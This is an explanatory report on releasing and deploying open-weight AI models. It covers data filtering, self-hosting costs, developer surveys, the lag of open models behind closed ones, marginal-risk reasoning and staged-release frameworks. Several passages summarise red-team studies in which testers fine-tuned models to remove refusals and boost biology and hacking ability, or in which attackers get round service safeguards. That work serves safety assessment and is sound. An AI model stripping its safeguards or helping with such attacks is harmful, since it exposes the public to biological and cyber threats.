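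*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also finds such dual-use knowledge hard to filter well, but argues that filtering is still the safer option while later safeguards are so weak. It suggests that a developer of closed models could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. A developer that publishes weights has to choose one version for everyone who downloads them, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

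How well filtering works also depends on how a team does it. Casper and colleagues cite research that found that filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Companies seldom say how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily work out why one filter succeeded and another failed.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to improve on filtering. It filtered medical text out of the training data and also adjusted the weights during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights, less than a thousandth of Ergo's size, then needed more than 20 times as much further training text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression can do more harm to the model's performance on other text, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

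Filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that further training on the missing genomes has improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter gave. The study therefore trained protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, to measure how much computation it takes to recover the abilities each one lost.

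### What users gain

The same lack of control that worries governments can be a good reason to choose open weights. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening, through no fault of their own, and had no date for its return. Someone with a downloaded model could have kept working. When Fable 5 came back, its customers had to accept a filter that interrupted more of their ordinary coding. Users of a downloaded model can refuse an update that makes their work harder.

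People who run an open-weight model on their own infrastructure can also keep sensitive data private. Anthropic stored customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this policy harmed its relations with customers. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026, it ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that this kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, from leaving the company.

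Customers who use open weights only through a third party's service get less of this protection. The host can close, raise its prices or receive a government order of its own, and moving elsewhere may take time. A hospital that can't tolerate an interruption should therefore keep a tested copy of the weights ready.

A vendor can't take a downloaded model away, but it can stop improving it. It may publish its next model under stricter terms or not at all, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026. Users then have to find and repair faults themselves, or pay someone else to do it. For a company with good engineers, independence may be worth the extra work. A small charity that wants a chatbot for its website may be better off with a vendor that can correct a fault overnight, even if that vendor can also switch the chatbot off.

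## From downloaded weights to a working service

An organisation that chooses open weights for independence has to do much of a vendor's work itself. Amazon's download page for Ergo gives one command to install a program called vLLM and another to start serving the model, but the second would fail on almost any office computer because even the smallest version of Ergo takes up 626 GB.

Suppose an accounting firm with 200 staff wants an assistant that can search its clients' files, but would rather not send those files to an AI company. Amazon has released the model the firm wants to use, but the firm still has several steps to take before the model is deployed, and two that continue for as long as the assistant runs.

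| Step | Who does it with a closed model's API | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check the source and version of the files | The provider | Someone downloads an altered copy with a similar name |
| Size the hardware | The provider | The team allows for the weights but not for long documents or many users |
| Choose inference software | The provider | The software doesn't support the model or the processors |
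| Add instructions, filters and tools | The provider supplies some filters; the firm does the rest | A tool can open files that the user may not see |
| Test the whole system | The provider tests the model; the firm tests its product | The team relies on the developer's published scores |
| Monitor it | The provider looks for misuse; the firm checks the answers | Nobody reads the logs |
| Install updates | The provider, sometimes sooner than the firm would like | Nobody has the job |

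### Checking the files

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, recommends tracing a model's origin and licensing history, particularly if someone has modified it or it came through an intermediary. The accounting firm should download from the developer's own account, record the exact version, and compare the files' checksums, short codes that change if the contents do. It should also prefer a format such as safetensors, which Ergo uses, because some older formats can run hidden code when opened.

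Firms can find it hard to avoid intermediaries, because the version of a model that fits their hardware may come from someone other than its developer. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM* mentions community-made 4-bit versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Alibaba's test results don't necessarily apply to these versions.

A model's label can also be wrong, so it should be checked. Hugging Face lists Ergo at 598 billion parameters, although it has 1.1 trillion. The software probably counts each packed pair of 4-bit weights as one. Anyone who sized a server from that label would buy about half the memory they needed.

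### How much memory a model needs

The calculation is short:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A byte is eight bits, so a weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds about 20% of the size of the weights for working memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits therefore needs 16 GB for its weights and about 3.2 GB of working memory. The table also gives the number of 80 GB processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that Ergo would need.

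| Precision | 8 billion parameters: weights | With 20% added | 1.1 trillion parameters: weights | With 20% added | 80 GB processors for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 GB | 19.2 GB | 2,200 GB | 2,640 GB | 33 |
| 8 bits | 8 GB | 9.6 GB | 1,100 GB | 1,320 GB | 17 |
| 4 bits | 4 GB | 4.8 GB | 550 GB | 660 GB | 9 |

At 4 bits, the small model runs comfortably on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer.

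Ergo's actual files are slightly larger than the calculation predicts. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives 2.22 TB, 1.17 TB and 626 GB for the three precisions. The difference is greatest at 4 bits, because such formats also store scaling factors and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. With 20% added, the 626 GB file needs ten 80 GB processors instead of nine. It would also fit on eight of Nvidia's H200s, which have 141 GB each. Solaiman and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $32,000 per H200, so eight would cost about $256,000, excluding the server.

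The 20% is only a rule of thumb. Most of the working memory holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the software doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, Solaiman and colleagues calculate that a text of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, needs 123 GB of cache. The weights take up 810 GB at 16 bits, so one such text stays within the 20%. If ten accountants each load a document of that length at the same time, they need 1,230 GB of cache, more than the weights take up.

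Newer models often use less cache per token, so the firm should look up the figure for its own model instead of using Llama's. NRP's *Managing AI Models*, a guide for people who run these systems, recommends a tool that reads the size of the weights from Hugging Face. The guide warns that the tool's estimate of the cache is incomplete, so the firm will have to measure the rest.

Fine-tuning can take far more memory than running a model. Solaiman and colleagues put full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 TB, about four times the size of its 16-bit weights. Training a small adapter takes much less memory but sometimes reduces performance.

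### Why idle experts still take up memory

The number to use in the formula is Ergo's full 1.1 trillion parameters, even though the model uses only 55 billion of them for each token. As in gpt-oss, a router picks a few experts for each token. Ergo's router picks 8 of 256, and one more expert works on every token.

The router selects experts again for each token, and at each layer its selection depends on what the previous layers have just computed, so the software can't determine far enough ahead which experts to load. It could read them from a disk on demand, but 55 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 27.5 GB. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would need almost four seconds to supply them for a single token. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would help, though probably not enough to serve an office full of people.

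Sharing the model among many users makes it even less practical to leave experts out. If the router chose experts at random, 100 tokens from different conversations would together use about 96% of those in a layer.

Activating few parameters makes a model faster and reduces the computation per token. HKU SPACE notes that the cost of serving Qwen3.8 depends on its 95 billion active parameters, but its 4-bit files take up about 1.2 TB because it has 2.4 trillion parameters in total.

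### Choosing inference software

Ollama is convenient for one person, but a service for 200 people needs software that can process many requests together, such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The firm should choose this software before it buys processors, because the recommended hardware can differ. For the 16-bit version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, vLLM (2026) lists eight H200s as sufficient, while SGLang's *Nemotron3 Ultra* lists sixteen. For the 4-bit version, vLLM's list includes eight H100s, while SGLang's includes only newer processors.

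Lambda, a company that rents out processors, tested the same model with 256 requests running at once. vLLM completed 450 of 512 requests on four of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, but only 229 on an H100 server. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM completed them all. Lambda calls its vLLM figures provisional, and each request asked for more than 65,000 tokens of output, which is more than most accountants would want. The results still show that a service that works well for one tester can fail when many people use it at once.

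Some managed services don't accept certain models. As of August 2026, Amazon's Bedrock Custom Model Import, which runs models that customers upload, could not run any of five leading open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) explains that the service supports only a fixed list of architectures, which did not include theirs, so compressing the files would not have helped.

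Amazon says Ergo works with both vLLM and SGLang. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that found it "a little unclear how easy that will be to do at first", since Amazon optimised the model for its own chips. Amazon's advertised speed of more than 400 tokens a second is for those chips, so the firm may not reach that speed on Nvidia hardware.

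### Building, testing and running the system

Once the inference software works, the firm can send text to the model and get text back. The firm then has roughly what an API customer starts with, but without the provider's filters.

The software has to wrap each message in the markers that the model learned during fine-tuning, a format called the chat template. Hugging Face's sample code for Ergo applies the template automatically. With the wrong template, a model may ignore its instructions or keep writing when it should stop, and the team may mistake this for a problem with the weights.

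Next the firm writes the system prompt, adds filters and connects the search tool. The tool should use the permissions of the employee who asks the question. If it can open every file, an employee who serves one client could obtain the accounts of that client's competitor. Telling the model to keep clients' affairs separate is weak protection against a cleverly worded question.

The firm should then test the version it will run, at the chosen precision and with everything connected, on questions its accountants have already answered. If the assistant gives last year's tax rate, the error may come from the model itself or from an old memo that the search tool found. Testing the model alone would miss a fault in the search results.

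After launch, the firm has to monitor use of the assistant, control access to it and fix security flaws. Cooley lists these among the duties an organisation takes on when it hosts its own model, along with complying with privacy and breach-notification law. The logs will contain client data, so they need as much protection as the files. Cooley also warns that the firm may have no indemnity, a provider's promise to cover certain legal claims. If the assistant copies protected text into a client's report, the firm may have to pay any resulting claim itself.

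Someone needs to be responsible for updates because they come from several sources and differ in urgency. A security patch for vLLM may have to be installed the same day, while a new version of the model can wait until someone has repeated the tests. Whoever installs an update should keep the old version in case the new one is worse at the firm's work.

### Availability and accessibility

Solaiman and colleagues call a model available when its developer has released it, and accessible when people can use it in practice. They group the conditions for access under three headings.

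Resourcing covers hardware, storage, electricity and the cost of each request. Technical usability covers the interface, the API, code documentation, the skill users need, and rules about who may use a service, such as a minimum age or a list of countries. Utility is whether the model meets a particular group's needs, such as support for its language, for images as well as text, or for long documents. For example, GPT-4's list of languages includes Swahili, which is not among the eight listed in Llama 3.1's documentation. A teacher in Tanzania might therefore get more from GPT-4, a closed model, even if she had the hardware to run Llama 3.1.

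A closed service that is easy to use may therefore reach more people than weights that few can run. In her talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked her audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one with Python. Far fewer had hosted one, even among people interested enough in AI to attend. She argues that the same applies to misuse. The man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in planning the attack, and he needed no technical skill to use it.

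This is a good argument against judging a release by its files alone, but the number of people who can use a model today only partly indicates its effects. A few skilled people can make an available model accessible to everyone else by building products on it, whether useful or harmful. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on image models. People have used these apps to make sexual images of others without consent, including images of minors.

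### The 2026 developer survey

In May 2026 the research company SlashData surveyed developers around the world for Mozilla. It reports that, of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. "Open" here generally means downloadable weights. Half used both kinds, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones.

Of the developers who used closed models, 63% had one in production (live use in a finished product), compared with 51% of those who used open models. Mozilla emphasises this 12-point gap. The gap is smaller among everyone surveyed, of whom about 45% had a closed model in production and 40% had an open one.

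Among the 1,411 respondents to a question about obstacles, the most common answer was high infrastructure or computing costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), and the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling (23%). Only 17% said the models didn't perform well enough, and 12% reported no major challenges. The answers differed a good deal by region, although Mozilla wrote in a heading that every region names the same blockers. In South America, 30% of respondents cited the complexity of deployment, compared with 11% in East Asia outside Greater China.

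Mozilla attributes the gap to tooling rather than capability. Its best evidence is a comparison by company size, based on 954 professional developers. The production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but for open models it stays between 53% and 57%. If money were the main problem, large companies should do better with open models too. In Mozilla's announcement, Álvaro Ruiz Cubero of SlashData calls the problem one of "missing infrastructure". People who had given up on open models also mentioned operational problems more often than continuing users did, but they did not mention cost or compliance more often.

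Mozilla campaigns for open source and would presumably rather find that open models lack tools than that they lack quality. The survey still supports Mozilla's explanation fairly well, though other causes probably contribute. Large companies may prefer closed vendors because they supply security certifications and a contract. The best open models are also some months behind closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about three months in December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Half the developers use both open and closed models, so some may be experimenting with open models they never intend to put in a product.

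### Open weights through someone else's API

The firm could instead pay a third party by the token to manage the hardware and inference software. Two days after Ergo's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, compared with Amazon's own prices of $1 and $3.

At these prices a small organisation can seldom save money by hosting a large model. Solaiman and colleagues found processors for rent at $8.25 an hour each in early 2025. Ten of them, enough for the 4-bit Ergo, would cost $1,980 a day, even if they sat idle overnight. At Amazon's prices the same money buys 990 million tokens of input and 330 million of output. A company may find or negotiate a lower rent, but 200 accountants would struggle to use that much text in a day.

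This route has become popular. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that gives developers a single connection to many companies' models. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through this gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about the whole market.

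Customers get a lower bill and the freedom to change hosts. Cooley notes that hosts may also offer support, established security controls and contractual protections that a self-hoster lacks. In return, customers give up some control over what they are using. One of Ergo's nine providers accepted only 262,000 tokens of text at a time, a quarter of the model's limit. Several listed 4-bit weights, while Amazon's entry gave no precision. Two hosts can therefore give different answers under the same model name, so a customer who switches should repeat the tests.

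The greater drawback for the accounting firm is that clients' files would leave the building. The firm may decide that a good contract is enough protection, or that its clients would never accept one as enough. Even then, it could spend a few dollars testing Ergo on invented accounts, through a host that uses the same 4-bit weights, to see whether the model does the work well before spending $256,000 on processors.

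## Choosing how far to open a model

Publishing the weights is the one release decision a developer can't take back, so it should come after several cheaper ones. The developer has five questions to answer, in this order:

1. What is the openness for, and would a lower level of access do?
2. What could other people make of the weights?
3. How much would that add to what they can already get?
4. Is the right choice a full release, a restricted or staged one, or none for now?
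5. What are the stages, and what would halt them?

### What the openness is for

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examine three arguments for publishing a model's weights: that doing so lets outsiders evaluate the model, speeds up useful progress, and spreads control over AI. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to open, "at least initially", and that developers can pursue the same aims in less risky ways, though they admit that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

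| Aim | A less risky way to pursue it | What still needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Deep access for approved researchers and auditors | Checks by people the developer would not have approved |
| Faster progress | API access, fine-tuning through an API, joint research projects | Much interpretability research, offline products, work in neglected languages |
| Wider control over AI | Giving outsiders a say in how the company develops and governs its models | Being able to keep running the model whatever the company decides |

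Supporters of open weights have good replies on evaluation. Tse and colleagues point out that testers who hold the weights can attack a model with the same tools that real attackers would use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that some of the institute's safety research requires weights. But a government institute can obtain weights under a contract, so its needs don't show that everyone should have them. A doctoral student with no contacts at the company that made the model has a stronger case for needing a public release.

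Their most persuasive example is Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026, which used GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of an intruder's actions. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that closed AI tools had blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Vetted access to a closed model with fewer refusals might have solved that problem if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the attack, but the data would have left its own machines. GLM 5.2 was already public by then, so the incident shows that defenders need some capable open model, but not that developers should open every new one.

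The substitutes are least convincing when the aim is to spread control. For example, a seat on an advisory board does little to help a hospital whose supplier has withdrawn the model it relies on.

A developer should write down its aim in opening a model and the lowest level of access that would achieve it. If it wants outsiders to check the model's medical advice for bias, an API with generous research access may be enough. If it wants the model to work in rural clinics without reliable internet, people have to be able to download it. But a small model may be good enough for the clinics, and in that case the developer can keep its strongest one closed.

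### What others could make of the weights

Developers have often estimated the harm from an open release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI object that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will alter the model first. They altered gpt-oss themselves before the company released it.

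OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure budget for computing time but could not have trained such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

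OpenAI asked whether an altered gpt-oss-120b could reach what the company calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

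| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly ahead on one in-house test, behind on the others | Level or behind |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run a separate set of biology tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. In the hacking tests, no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, and the company released the weights.

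The study could have overestimated or underestimated the added risk of releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although they published enough of their method for outsiders to criticise it.

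Such results also go out of date. In 2026 AISI tested open models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model less than seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders and differed from the one OpenAI used, but the result suggests that a developer can no longer assume an open model will fail at the start.

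Few developers can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people who might misuse a model: ordinary users with published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. A small company could at least test what the first two groups can do. But it can't safely ignore the others, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

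Tse and colleagues also recommend measuring the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. A developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release.

### How much a release would add

Bengio defines marginal risk as the risk an open release adds beyond that of existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little risk if a search engine finds the same instructions in seconds.

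Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Basdevant and colleagues summarise. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its new model to write fraudulent emails in 40 languages. It would have to:

1. **Specify the threat:** who would send the emails, to whom, and what they would gain.
2. **Estimate the existing risk:** how much of this fraud people already commit with other tools.
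3. **Examine existing defences:** how many such emails spam filters and banks already stop.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk:** whether people using the new model write emails that fool more recipients than people using an older one.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against:** whether the filters could adapt, and how soon.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions:** for example, that criminals behave like the volunteers in the experiment.

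Experiments like the one in the fourth step are called uplift studies, and they are more informative than test scores alone. For example, a developer may find that the new model writes much better emails but that banks stop the payments anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to earlier research on the risks of open models and in many cases found the evidence lacking. This is a fair criticism of people who list everything a model could do without asking what criminals already do. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that the risks are small, because the missing comparisons could have shown large risks or small ones.

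### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer that compares its model with existing ones needs to know how far ahead the closed models are. Raschka measures this as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon Ergo lagged by 175 days.

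Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a different method for the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's.

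Epoch AI's average includes the weeks between open releases, when the gap grows, while Raschka's figures are for launch days. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, although the model had not changed.

The lag also depends on which tests are used to measure it. *How far behind are open models*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger gap on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily for the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate for hacking.

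| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, at release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
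| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For a release decision, open models' lag behind closed ones in the dangerous field matters more than their lag in general ability. AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model.

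### Two mistakes in choosing the baseline

Comparing an open model with closed ones can mislead, because models with the same score can offer very different help to a criminal. Ergo reached a score that Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June, so Amazon could say that the public had had access to a model this capable for almost six months. But Fable 5 came with filters and with accounts that Anthropic could close, and Ergo's weights come with neither.

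The better baseline for misuse is usually the strongest open-weight model already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 when Ergo came out with 323, so Ergo probably added little overall to what people could do with downloaded weights. It could still have added something in a particular field, such as hacking. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data, and which model is better at hacking can't be judged from a general index.

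Attackers can also get round the safeguards on a guarded service. Wallace and colleagues accounted for this by comparing gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse. This is a sensible estimate of the most an attacker could get from o3. But a developer that treats this maximum as what attackers normally get will make its own release look safer than it is.

The other mistake is to compare a deployed system with a bare model. In a Mozilla chart, an open model comes within two points of Fable 5, but Mozilla notes under the chart that Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol were "scored as deployed systems with fallbacks". An older model answers when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, so the score measures a combination of models, and Fable 5 alone may lead by more than two points. Other comparisons could overstate the closed model's lead, for instance if the closed system can search the web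 and the open model can't. A developer should test both with the same tools and, where possible, without filters.

The baseline should also include price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. An open model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add risk if it lets an attacker try twice as often for the same money.

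### How small additions add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline for each release already includes the effects of earlier ones. Bengio calls the result a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk lead to a dangerous technology that nobody would have released in one step.

Suppose every release raises the risk by the same proportion, g, over the one before. After n releases the risk is:

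Risk after n releases = starting risk × (1 + g)ⁿ

| Added by each release | Risk after 5 releases | Risk after 10 releases | First release to exceed 1.5 times the starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.10 times | 1.22 times | 21st |
| 5% | 1.28 times | 1.63 times | 9th |
| 10% | 1.61 times | 2.59 times | 5th |

A developer that accepts any increase of up to 10% per release would approve all ten releases in the bottom row, although together they more than double the risk. A developer with a fixed limit of 1.5 times the starting risk would reject the fifth. Nobody can measure such risks to the nearest 10%, and the calculation assumes that defences never improve. If better defences cut the risk by 5% between releases, ten increases of 5% would leave it almost unchanged.

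Companies can also justify their releases by pointing to one another. One company publishes a model because a rival's is nearly as good, and the rival then publishes a slightly better one for the same reason. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

Wallace and colleagues accept the objection, even though their own case for releasing gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any clear jump. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that several open models had similar scores on one of OpenAI's biology tests, and that the best models, open and closed, were within five percentage points of the estimate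 for human experts. On such a test, a new model can score about the same as existing models and still be close to expert level.

Marginal risk is still a useful measure, because without it a developer might withhold a harmless model because of abilities that everyone already has. The developer should also set a limit on total risk beforehand and not raise it each time a competitor publishes something.

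### Full release, restricted release or none for now

In a framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reported problems |
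| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues assess four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile training, and how well society could withstand the harm. They set lower limits for open weights than for a hosted model. A company might reasonably use a monitored API to offer a model with some hacking ability, yet put the same model in the yellow or red zone if it planned to publish the weights.

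A model's zone depends partly on society's defences, so it can change even if the model doesn't. A hacking model that is too dangerous in March may be acceptable in September if software companies have fixed the flaws it can find by then. "Suspension" is therefore a better word than "ban". A released model may also later turn out to belong in the red zone. The developer can't recall it, so hosting sites and defenders have to deal with the consequences.

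Under this scheme, gpt-oss would probably have been rated green in August 2025, because OpenAI had tested altered versions and found the remaining risk acceptable. This rating is an inference from OpenAI's own tests, and a stricter assessor could have chosen yellow because of the strong biology scores.

The zones leave a lot to the developer's judgement. The framework has no formula for combining the four factors, and it takes its red lines from a companion document. Two companies could put the same model in different zones and both claim to have followed the framework. Z.AI also develops open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in how far models are opened. Even so, a company that has to name a zone and give its reasons is easier to criticise than one that only says its model is safe.

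Some of the yellow options are safer than others. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among them, but an approved user can leak the files, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA. If a leak would be unacceptable, the developer should keep the weights and let approved users access the model through a service.

Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show credible evidence that the risks can be managed before opening a model. The industry's supporters of open weights prefer restrictions tied to demonstrated harms. The choice between these approaches matters most when tests are inconclusive, which may be often. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk. A developer can accept that uncertainty when opening a translation model, but it is a good reason to wait before opening a model that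 might help someone start an epidemic.

### Staged releases in practice

A staged release gives the developer time to learn before widening access. GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were all released in stages, but the kinds of stages were very different.

| Model | First stage | Later stages | Time before the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Weights of the smallest version | Weights of three larger versions | Nine months |
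| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Vetted security partners test the model | Wider access and an API, then the weights | Two months at most after its August announcement |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | A service, on 23 October | The weights, on 4 November | 12 days |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use the largest version to produce misleading text in bulk. Between releases, it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. When it published the largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or it may never have been necessary, and the release alone doesn't show which. Two recent graduates had already published their own copy of the largest version by August, so OpenAI had less control over the schedule than it appeared to.

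Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of harmful use. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. A model that may be good at hacking is better released to vetted partners before the general public, because the partners know what to look for and can start fixing their own systems.

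In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A staged release can therefore still end with a powerful hacking tool in public hands. This doesn't prove that Z.AI's stages failed, since its partners may have found similar abilities and judged them acceptable.

Moonshot relied more on changing the model than on its release schedule. Leaving cyberattack material out of the training data carries over to downloaded copies, unlike a filter on a service, but it doesn't address other kinds of misuse.

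Twelve days of service can reveal software bugs, common complaints and some jailbreaks, but that is hardly enough time for outsiders to repeat a study like OpenAI's or for thousands of companies to repair their systems. Some testers can't start until the weights are public. Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, at the end of July, and AISI planned to test them after that. By then, its findings could help defenders but could no longer affect Moonshot's decision to release them.

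During a hosted stage, the developer can see what people ask for, but only from a model that still has its refusals and filters. A month with little misuse on the API is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once people can remove those safeguards.

### What would halt the next stage

A schedule of dates is only a slow launch unless somebody can stop it. The developer should decide before the first stage what result would halt the next one, and give the decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. For a model in the yellow zone, the plan might look like this:

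| Stage | What the developer needs to learn | What would halt the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests inside the company | What the weights can do after hostile training | An altered version exceeds the fixed limit on risk |
| Vetted partners | Whether specialists can get dangerous help that no open model already gives | They can, and defenders aren't ready |
| Public API | What people try to do, and which faults the tests missed | A serious fault remains, or the model has changed enough to need new tests |
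| Weights | How people alter the model and what they build | Nothing, for this model, but the results should affect the next release |

The conditions for release have to be specific enough that a model can fail them. If a company says only "We will pause if we find significant risks", it can decide afterwards what counts as significant. A condition such as "We will not publish the weights if an altered version scores higher than any open model on this hacking test" can stop a launch even when everyone would rather go ahead.

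It also helps to avoid promising a release date for the weights. Customers who have bought servers for a promised download will be angry about a delay, and the company may look for reasons to ignore a bad result.

### The case for wide release

In July 2026 these questions became a political dispute in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face, published a letter supporting open weights on 24 July.

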